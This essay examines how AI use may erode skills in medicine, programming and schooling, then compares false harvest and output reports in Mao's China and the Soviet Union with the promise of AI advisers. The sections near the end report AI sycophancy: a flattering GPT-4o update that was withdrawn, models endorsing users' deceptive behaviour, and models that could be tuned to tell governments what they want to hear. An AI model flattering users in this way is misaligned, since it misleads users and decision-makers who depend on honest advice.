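A trade with many customers can still be fragile if they all depend on the same systems. British potters sold to thousands of households rather than to one palace, but those households all relied on the same coins, roads and army spending. When these failed, the potters lost most of their buyers together, much as three hospitals on one cloud provider would all lose their booking systems in an outage.

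A craft passed on by apprenticeship can recover only while someone trained in it can still teach. Suppose the last apprentice potter in a district finishes training in 410, aged 20, and works until he is 50. In 430, a buyer who wants wheel-made pots can still pay him to make them and to teach someone else. By 450 he is dead or has been retired for ten years, and his kiln has probably collapsed.

Written instructions don't fully remove this limit. The Roman architect Vitruvius wrote down recipes for lime mortar in the first century BC. Yet when the English abbot Benedict Biscop wanted a stone church at Wearmouth, in north-east England, in the 670s, he went to Gaul and brought back masons. According to the monk Bede, who grew up in Biscop's monasteries, Biscop later sent for glassmakers, who taught the English their craft while they worked.

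## What doctors, programmers and students lose when AI does the work

A hospital that wanted to work without AI today would be much better placed than Benedict Biscop was when he needed masons, because it would have textbooks, training courses and many doctors who trained before AI arrived. But its experienced doctors might have become worse at whatever the AI handles, its younger doctors might never have become good at it, and it might have hired too few beginners to replace those who retire. People call all three problems deskilling, though the evidence for each is different and some would take much longer to fix than others.

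### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

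*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors detected adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop equivalent to about 60 patients in every 1,000. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

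AI may not have caused the whole drop, because the study had no comparison group of centres without the software. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31 percent lower odds of detecting an adenoma. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or a longer trend could also have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

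The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised to find a steeper decline in centres with higher starting rates. Some of this may be chance, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will often do less well in the next three. But that would not explain why the average fell.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it, too few to compare reliably.

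For patients as a group, the net effect depends largely on how often doctors use AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection rises by 8.1 points with AI and falls by 6 points without it, a centre finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses AI in at least 43 percent of examinations. That threshold would be higher if doctors in those trials also got worse at working without AI, because the 8.1 points would then overstate how much AI improved on their original performance.

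### A Norwegian trial without the same loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
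|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after AI than before it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If they are right, the loss may come from a habit that fades once doctors stop using the software. They mention an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for AI to place a marker might search less thoroughly on a day without it.

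Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their results. The trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations after using AI, and all of them had gained practice, which could hide a decline.

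Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. General improvement over those years could again have hidden some loss. The evidence so far makes a temporary drop in performance plausible, but shows little sign that experienced doctors permanently lose the skill.

### Programmers who finish without learning

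A beginner has no earlier skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people learning something new. They did the research through a programme run by Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and employs Tamkin.

The researchers recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone got written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half also had a chatbot that could write the full solutions. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

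The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percent of the marks, though the paper gives the gap as 17 percent. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. But everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need when they check code written by AI. During the tasks, people without AI had run into a median of three errors and had to work out the causes themselves. The median in the AI group was one.

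Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
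| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations learned far more than those who asked only for results. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. Copying the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no clear difference to quiz scores.

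An hour with an unfamiliar library is also weak evidence about what happens over a career. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study. Someone who used Trio at work would use it again the next day and might catch up. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, because agents need even less human involvement, but they tested only a chatbot.

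Their early trial runs also showed how hard it can be to keep people from using AI. In the first, 35 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

Training with AI does not always leave beginners worse off. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, but the result is plausible. Software that marks a growth the trainee missed may teach her what to look for, whereas a chatbot that produces finished code removes the work a beginning programmer would have learned from.

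### Better homework and worse tests

A much larger experiment, led by Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, compared two ways of giving students AI. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the term's mathematics.

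One group practised with only textbooks and notes, and another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used a tutor version, built with input from teachers, that gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*. All three groups then took a test without AI. The table uses results from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, with the textbook group set at 100.

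| | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor version | 227 | About 100 |

The practice work alone would have misled a teacher into thinking that both AI groups were learning faster. The group with the plain chatbot learned less than the students who worked alone, probably because many used it to get answers. The tutor version avoided that harm, but the students who used it did no better on the test than those who had worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

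A few weeks of mathematics at one school cannot show what happens over years of education, and the chatbots were early ones. Still, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern in other controlled experiments. People often do better work with AI, but their later ability to work without it stays the same or falls, and the result depends heavily on how the tool works. The paper argues that if AI were eroding learning across society, this would be hard to detect, because most of the data on AI use measures what people can already do and very little of it measures what beginners are learning. It does not claim that this erosion is happening.

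### Fewer places for beginners

A profession can lose skills by training fewer people, even if AI doesn't harm anyone's learning. Suppose a law firm needs five juniors to read contracts, but only two once AI does most of the reading. The firm saves three salaries. It has little reason to train extra lawyers for the profession's future, because a rival could hire them as soon as they became useful.

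The best-known evidence that this may be happening comes from a 2025 study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

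Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for events that affected a whole company, so a slump at one employer should not explain the gap. But a company that is short of money may stop hiring juniors before it dismisses experienced staff, with or without AI.

Danish research from the same year found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. That is reassuring for people who already have jobs, but it is weaker evidence about people looking for their first one. AI probably explains some of the American decline, but the payroll records cannot show how much.

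A drop in hiring can do damage long before it causes a visible shortage. In a profession of 3,000 people with 30-year careers, 100 people would join and 100 would retire in a normal year. If it hired only 50 a year for five years, it would shrink by just 8 percent, to 2,750, and AI might more than cover the missing work. But 15 years later, the group with 15 to 20 years' experience would be half its normal size. The profession could raise salaries or recruit from abroad, but it would need at least 15 years to train new people to that level of experience.

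Unlike the potters of post-Roman Britain, a modern profession could stop training successors while demand for its work is still growing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) discusses a model by Ide in which firms that automate entry-level tasks slow long-term growth, because beginners no longer pick up tacit knowledge by working beside experts.

### How good advice could shrink shared knowledge

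Acemoglu and colleagues' own model describes a wider loss, in which AI advice helps each person who uses it but gradually reduces what the whole community knows. They distinguish general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both to choose the right treatment.

In the model, the effort of learning produces both kinds of knowledge at once. A doctor who puzzles over an unusual patient learns about that patient and about the disease, and other doctors can later use what she learned about the disease. But she considers only her own patient when deciding how hard to work, because her contribution to medicine as a whole is tiny and earns her nothing.

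When AI gives a doctor accurate advice about a patient, she sensibly puts in less effort, and the patient may do better than before. But she also contributes less to general medical knowledge. When thousands of doctors do the same, the next generation inherits less of that knowledge. Their own efforts then become less useful, because a doctor who does not understand a disease can learn little from a patient's symptoms.

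General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, X, with a higher number meaning smaller errors. Each generation passes on a stock given by:

1 / next X = 1 / (X + new learning) + drift

Drift is the uncertainty that change in the world adds. Suppose X is 5, new learning adds 5 and drift is 0.1. The next X is then 1/(1/10 + 0.1) = 5, so knowledge holds steady. If AI leads people to learn less, so that new learning adds only 2, the next X is about 4.1. X would settle near 3.6 if people kept learning at that rate, but in the model they cut their effort further as X falls.

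In the model, knowledge either settles at a lower level or disappears, depending on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. Economists call this responsiveness elasticity, and its critical value in the model is 4. At that value, a 10 percent fall in the reward for a little more effort would cut effort by about a third.

This threshold arises from what happens when very little general knowledge is left. If the remaining stock halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter as much effort. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls to half, which is more than maintenance requires, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the remaining knowledge is lost.

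Better AI advice reduces general knowledge even below the threshold, but it creates this trap only above it. There, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses what it has. If the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge always collapses, wherever the community starts. As AI accuracy approaches that level, people can end up knowing less about their own cases than they would with weaker AI, because they lose more by learning less themselves than they gain from the better advice.

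People's long-run welfare in the model therefore rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. According to the Stone Center at MIT, which published the paper, the best policy in the model if knowledge had fallen too far would be a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a less drastic remedy, better ways of sharing what people learn, always improves welfare and makes collapse less likely.

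### The assumptions behind the collapse

The threshold of 4 comes from the model's equations, and nobody has measured how elastic effort is for doctors, programmers or anyone else. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) treats this missing measurement as one of the model's main weaknesses. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards can make effort less elastic. A medical student has to pass anatomy whether or not an AI model would score higher, so medicine may be safer than a hobby or an unregulated trade.

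The basic model also assumes that AI supplies no general knowledge. That is hard to accept for AI in general, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing new proteins. In an extension, they let AI generate some general knowledge without human effort. Their main results still hold if this is an imperfect substitute for human learning, except that knowledge no longer falls to zero. The model's warning about lost knowledge would not apply if AI did most research well, though people might then depend on AI completely.

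Another assumption is that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. This makes the collapse more severe than it might be in practice. A patient who takes the right pill on an AI model's advice recovers even if she knows nothing about bacteria.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and she argues that adding them would change the paper's results on stability. Older people would slow a collapse and might prevent one by persuading the young to learn. But young people who learn little will have less to teach when they grow old.

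The model does fit some recent changes. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues also point to less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. But the number of posts only roughly measures how much knowledge people share. The public loses almost nothing when AI privately answers a question that 50 people have already asked on the site, but it does lose knowledge when someone solves a new problem with AI and never writes down the answer.

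So the model shows how knowledge could collapse among sensible people using good tools, but not that a collapse is likely. Henrich's model of ancient skill loss has the same limit.

### How long it takes to get a skill back

People still want the work that doctors, programmers and mathematics teachers do, and much of what they know is in books and videos. Their skills are therefore much less likely to be lost permanently than the ability to write Linear B was, but how long it takes to recover them still matters.

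People usually relearn faster than they first learned. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, and a month later he could relearn a list in about a fifth less time. A doctor's practised skill probably lasts much better than the memory of nonsense syllables. The Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill in colonoscopy, so it did not measure how many days or examinations a doctor would need to recover, though its result is consistent with a quick recovery.

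Someone who never had the skill needs longer. In the Trio experiment, most programmers without AI finished both tasks within 35 minutes using written instructions, so a company that discovered such a gap could fill it in an afternoon. Colonoscopy is much harder to learn. Earlier research cited by Pedersen and colleagues suggests that a trainee needs about 325 examinations to reach an adequate detection rate in male patients and 539 in female patients. A trainee doing ten a week would need just over a year to reach the larger number. She would also need a supervisor who could find growths without AI. Such supervisors are easy to find today, but might not be after a generation of doctors had trained only with AI.

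AI could do some of this teaching. A hospital could show trainees recorded examinations, ask them to mark the growths and then show them what the software had found. Roman potters left no similar teaching material. But the hospital would have to train people while the software still worked, since they tend to need the skill most urgently after the software stops working.

A slow recovery does little harm if the work can wait. A hospital can postpone most routine colonoscopies during a two-day outage, but a pilot whose automatic controls fail has to fly with whatever skill she has at that moment.

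### Skills that people can afford to lose

Engineers once multiplied with slide rules, and few could use one now. Hardly anyone suffers from this, because calculators are cheap, many companies make them, and an engineer with a broken one can borrow another. A calculator's answers are also easy to check. Someone who still has a feel for numbers can tell that 3,990 is ten times too large for 19 times 21.

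Colonoscopy software is harder to check in this way. If both the software and the doctor miss a growth, no one may know until the patient becomes ill years later. Doctors' skill at spotting growths is therefore useful even when the software is working normally, because they may catch what it misses. A hospital could safely let that skill fade only if it had good evidence that doctors no longer found anything the software had missed.

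Some skills in a job matter less than others. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can easily correct mistakes in syntax, the exact wording and punctuation of code, with AI or a web search. A programmer who cannot work out why a program fails has a bigger problem, because she also cannot tell whether the AI's repair worked.

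## False reports in Mao's China and the Soviet Union, and whether AI advisers would correct them

A programmer who doubts an AI model's repair can run the program and see whether it crashes, but a government that receives false harvest figures may not discover the error until people starve. This happened in China between 1959 and 1961, in the deadliest famine on record. AI might have helped by measuring the harvest directly, or by giving leaders the bad news that officials were afraid to report. How much it could have helped depends on what China's leaders did not know and what they knew but would not act on.

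### How the harvest grew on paper

In 1958 Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output quickly. About 80 percent of the population worked in agriculture, and the state controlled nearly all the food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how collectives stored grain in common and fed people in shared kitchens. After each autumn harvest the state took grain for the cities, exports and reserves. It also banned private stores of grain and stopped peasants from moving away, so a village that handed over too much had few other ways to feed itself.

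Officials had just seen that criticizing the party was dangerous. In 1957 Mao invited people to point out the party's faults and then punished those who did. The party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and took away their jobs and freedom. According to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), the main reason for the label was criticism of official policies, especially on grain.

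Local officials then competed to announce record crops, and the party newspaper celebrated them in hundreds of articles. Mao welcomed the claims because they helped him silence colleagues who doubted his plan. According to estimates cited by He and Wu, reported national grain output was 88 percent too high in 1958 and 59 percent too high in 1959. Some of the claims were absurd, but small exaggerations can also produce a large error. If a commune, a county and a province each add 17 percent to the figure they pass on, the final figure is 60 percent too high.

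The false figures did harm because the state based its demands on them. It told officials to collect 80 to 90 percent of the surplus, meaning the grain left after a village had met its own needs. In the invented example below, a commune harvests 1,000 tonnes and the state takes 85 percent of the reported surplus.

| Tonnes of grain | Honest report | Inflated report |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest reported | 1,000 | 1,600 |
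| Needed for food and seed | 700 | 700 |
| Surplus on paper | 300 | 900 |
| Taken by the state | 255 | 765 |
| Actually left | 745 | 235 |

An official who had reported 1,600 tonnes could not easily explain why the grain was missing. Many officials accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations. Bernstein (2013), reviewing the party documents collected in *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, describes a county in Sichuan where officials tortured their subordinates to make them find hidden grain, and the subordinates then tortured villagers. One commune's party secretary declared that any official who took no part in the beatings was a rightist.

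The state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13 percent. In the 1959–60 collection season it seized 39.7 percent of the crop, or about 28 percent after selling some back to the countryside. Deaths peaked the following spring, after the villages had eaten what was left.

### How many people died

Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap famine run from 16.5 million to 45 million. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, gives a narrower range of 18 million to 32.5 million from specialist demographers. He criticises the highest figure, the historian Frank Dikötter's, because Dikötter added half again to the demographers' upper estimate based on discrepancies between archives and published local records.

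Estimates of the famine's death toll differ partly because historians disagree about how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 people a year, which Ó Gráda thinks is implausibly low for such a poor country. In a population of about 650 million, raising that rate to 15 would lower a three-year famine toll by nearly 10 million.

### Ambition, fear and over-collection

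Officials may have taken too much grain to advance their careers in the party. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternates, a lower rank. Excess grain collection was about 3 percent higher under the alternates. They argued that alternates had more to gain, because promotion to full membership brought much greater privileges, while full members had little chance of rising further. They calculated that rank alone explained about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

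That result is no longer safe to rely on. The *American Political Science Review*, which published it, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that possible errors make the core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared leaders ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups and found a gap in grain collection three times the average gap. This comparison is better designed, since leaders close to the line should be more alike, but it comes from one of the same researchers, so it is not independent confirmation.

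The evidence that fear led to false reports is somewhat stronger. He and Wu gathered records of the 1957 purge from about 1,400 counties. Where the party had purged more people, officials exaggerated harvests more and took too much grain more often, and more people died. A county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with too little grain than a county with 55. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per 1,000, compared with 26.

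The increase in deaths is modest, so the purge's intensity does not explain most of the differences between counties. About a third of counties had no usable purge records, probably because of censorship. He and Wu think these problems make their estimate too low. Their comparison also cannot measure the fear that all counties shared, since every official in China knew about the campaign.

### Quotas that could not follow the harvest

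Honest officials might not have prevented the famine. Meng and colleagues argue that the state set each region's grain quota in advance and could not adjust it after a bad harvest. Checking production figures often took more than a year, so the state based quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier.

Their example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. The government expects an average harvest and sets fixed quotas to divide it equally among them. The harvest then comes in a fifth below average.

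| Tonnes | Normal harvest | Poor harvest | Fixed quota | Food after the poor harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 taken | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 taken | 107 |
| City | 0 | 0 | 134 received | 134 |

Region A grows the most food but is the only one of the three places that goes hungry. Yet the poor harvest totals 336 tonnes, enough to give each place 112 tonnes if the government could redistribute it.

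Meng and colleagues found that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, but only during the famine. They calculate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. They estimate that the countryside as a whole kept 2,329 calories per person a day from the 1959 harvest, nearly three times what they think people needed to stay alive. If these figures are right, the famine came from how the state divided the food.

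The calorie estimate may be too high. Ó Gráda notes that output figures from the period may still contain some exaggeration and may count grain before husking, which would leave planners a much smaller margin. He also found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell most. A province can grow plenty of grain per person and still be poor, so both findings could be right, but the geography of the famine is less settled than either finding alone suggests.

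Fixed quotas made some sense because local leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages, and a quota that ignored the current year's report gave them no reason to lie. Past under-reporting also made true reports of crop failure easy to dismiss as attempts to cheat the state.

### What Mao knew

The leaders in Beijing always knew something of what was happening. The table combines Bernstein's account of the party documents with his earlier article, *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006).

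| Date | News that reached the leaders | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | Acute food shortages in 16 provinces and regions | The party's central office blamed local officials |
| Late 1958 | Starvation and exhaustion, including 40,000 deaths in Yunnan | Mao condemned the abuses but kept the Leap |
| July 1959 | A minister's criticism of the Leap | Mao removed him and revived the Leap |
| Spring 1960 | Abnormal deaths | Mao expressed concern but did not force a change |
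| October 1960 | About 1.05 million deaths in the prefecture of Xinyang | Mao ordered investigations, and concessions to peasants followed |

In July 1959, when the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort, Defence Minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a letter about the shortcomings of the Great Leap Forward. Mao circulated it among the top leaders, and Peng lost all his positions. Li (1999), in *No Dissent*, an insider's account, recalls that the meeting began in an upbeat mood and that he had expected it to correct the radical policies.

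Mao began his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959) by advising colleagues who wanted to hear only good things to listen to bad things too. After Peng's dismissal, it would have been unwise to rely on that advice and bring Mao bad news.

Lushan is an imperfect example of a ruler punishing a warning. Ó Gráda notes that Peng protested less about famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase. But Meng and colleagues say he was the only high-level leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, and they think the state might have taken less grain that autumn if the other leaders had believed him. The state began collecting the grain about four months after he wrote, and the worst of the deaths came a few months after that.

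Punishing Peng also left Mao less informed. A new campaign against rightists followed, and in 1961 it emerged that the party had wrongly labelled 70 percent of 3.65 million officials. Local officials hid the truth to protect themselves. In Guizhou, a county party secretary told the police to withhold 100 letters, including one to Mao in which a propaganda official reported mass starvation. The party sent that official to hard labour. In one Sichuan county, villagers walked to other counties to post their letters.

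Messages could also change on the way down. At a meeting in March 1959 Mao said it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Bernstein reads this as exaggeration, since Mao worried on other occasions about far fewer deaths. But a poster soon appeared in Shandong claiming that Mao had ordered half the population to starve, and Bernstein thinks such talk may have encouraged officials to collect grain regardless of the consequences.

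Historians disagree about how to describe Mao's part. Bernstein argues that he wilfully ignored what 1958 had taught him. Ó Gráda calls it reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance, and notes that Mao was visibly shaken by the Xinyang report. Both can be true, since Mao probably did not know the scale of the deaths in early 1960, but he had seen the same policies kill people before and had punished the man who objected.

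### A famine under a state that survived

China's famine was not a collapse in Tainter's sense, because the party, army and planning system stayed in place, and the party still governs. From the summer of 1960 the government sent workers back to their villages, let families cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes on small plots, and sometimes ignored illegal food trading. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more grain than it exported.

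The state had the means to help long before it did. The rescue drew down 30 million tonnes of grain reserves, enough to feed nearly 160 million people for a year by the calorie standard that Meng and colleagues use for people doing heavy work.

The Chinese government cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. It also blamed the famine on the weather and corrupt local officials, and let peasants punish some of those officials. A government can therefore make a catastrophic error, correct the policy, shift much of the blame and remain in power.

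### Soviet figures and the network that nobody built

The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 fits Tainter's definition of collapse at the level of the state. The ruling party lost power, and the central government and planning system disappeared. Daily life became much harder, but the 15 successor countries kept their cities, schools and power stations.

Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they had reason to overstate their output. Some reported goods that did not exist. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported hundreds of thousands of tonnes of cotton a year that nobody had grown. Factories could also alter a product slightly, charge more for it and report the higher price as extra output.

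In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published a recalculation of Soviet economic growth in the magazine *Novy Mir*. According to official figures, national income had grown about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, or about 8 percent a year. Khanin and Selyunin estimated that it had grown six- or sevenfold, or a little over 3 percent a year. Khanin relied heavily on physical quantities, such as electricity and materials, which are harder to inflate than values in roubles. Most Western estimates fell between the two.

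About 25 years earlier, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov had begun planning a national network to collect such data automatically. Computers at thousands of factories and offices would send figures through regional centres to Moscow, and planners would see production and shortages almost as they happened. In 1970 the country's top leaders approved only a reduced version, but Glushkov kept working on the idea for the rest of his life.

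The full network was not built partly because it would have cost many billions of roubles. The finance ministry and the central statistical office also cared who would run it, because each feared losing influence to the other. Industrial ministries did not want outsiders to see their figures, and factory managers kept hidden stocks of materials in case a supplier failed them. Many ministries built their own computer systems, which could not exchange data with one another. The engineering was difficult, but the people whose figures the network would have exposed also had a say in whether to build it.

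Glushkov's network might have disappointed him even if it had been completed. If a manager had reported 1,200 tractors after making 1,000, the network would only have brought the wrong number to Moscow sooner. The planners would have needed independent measurements as well as faster reports.

False statistics do not explain the Soviet collapse by themselves. They may have hidden the economy's decline for years, but the decline continued after Khanin and Selyunin openly published accurate figures four years before the collapse. The leadership was already trying to reform the economy by then. Falling oil income, budget deficits, national movements in the republics and the reforms themselves also contributed.

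### What an AI adviser could add

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that very capable AI advisers could greatly improve government decisions if people had good reason to trust them. Leaders could check an adviser's record of predictions, and rival parties could each consult systems they trusted. If those systems agreed, a politician would find it harder to dismiss their advice as partisan.

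AI might help most with harvests by measuring them. Satellites can photograph every field, and software can estimate the size of the crop from its colour and growth. With such a tool, a planner in 1959 would not have had to rely on a county official's report or wait a year to check it. In the three-region example, a reliable estimate before collection would show that region A had 200 tonnes rather than the expected 240. The government could then cut A's quota, as long as it was willing to send less to the city.

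The economist Luis Martinez (2022) used satellite data to compare countries' reported growth with changes in the light they give off at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so real growth of 3 percent would be reported as roughly 4 percent.

Night lights follow economic activity only loosely, so they are better for finding a pattern across many countries than for correcting one country's figure for one year. An official who knew the lights were being measured could leave street lamps on to raise the reading. Satellite images can also show a wheat field, but not how much grain is in a village store or whether anyone is eating it.

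### Falsified data and flattering answers

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made the opposing case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. Autocrats lack the corrections that elections and a free press provide, and may hope that AI will fill the gap. But AI learns from data that fear and censorship have already distorted, so it may repeat the regime's mistakes in a form that looks objective, and the ruler will trust them more.

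China's records show why more data would not correct false reports. If 100 counties each make an honest random error of about 10 percent, the error in their average will be only about 1 percent. If all 100 exaggerate by 60 percent, the average will still be 60 percent too high. A model trained on official reports and newspapers from 1958 would have repeated the false claim that harvests had soared. To correct it, the model would have needed soil samples, satellite images or the letters that officials were hiding.

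AI models can also introduce errors by telling users what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people often prefer agreeable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the controls on flattery.

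Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 with questions about personal behaviour. The models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who received flattering answers became more certain they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated those answers higher and trusted the model more.

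In another 2025 study, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15 percent of cases and from a wrong answer to a correct one in about 44 percent, so yielding to a challenge isn't always harmful.

These experiments involved ordinary users and personal quarrels, so the results may not apply to a minister asking about a grain forecast. Companies have also replaced the models tested, and developers can train new ones to flatter less. But the participants' preference for flattery is more worrying for governments than the models' flattery, because a new model does not change what its users like to hear.

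### Who chooses, trains and switches off the adviser

An AI model has no career or family to protect, so it would not fear a purge. Leaders might also find its advice easier to accept. Peng was a marshal with a following in the army, and Mao may have seen his letter as a challenge to his own position. Private advice from a machine would not pose that threat. Mao also had reason to want accurate figures. In 1957 he had warned party members against repeating Stalin's mistake of taking so much grain that the peasants turned against the government.

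Yet the people around the adviser would still have careers to protect. Suppose a grain ministry asks three companies' models to forecast a harvest that turns out to be 100 million tonnes, and they predict 100, 110 and 125 million. If the ministry keeps renewing its contract with the company whose model gives the highest forecast, the other companies will learn that high forecasts win contracts, even if nobody orders them to lie.

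Training gives officials another way to shape the advice. They could reward answers that support current policy, much as Mao rewarded counties that reported record crops, or leave embarrassing records out of the training data. Retraining a model would also be quicker than purging officials and easier to hide, since no one would go to prison and the public might never learn that an earlier version had given a different answer.

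A government that cannot change a model's advice can stop using the model, or cut off its satellite images so that it has to work from official reports. In Argentina, the government kept publishing false inflation figures even after independent measurement had exposed them. From 2007 it interfered with the national statistics office and understated inflation. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet and found inflation of about 20 percent a year between late 2007 and early 2011, when the official rate averaged about 8 percent. Officials fined private economists who published rival estimates, and trustworthy official figures returned only after a change of government.

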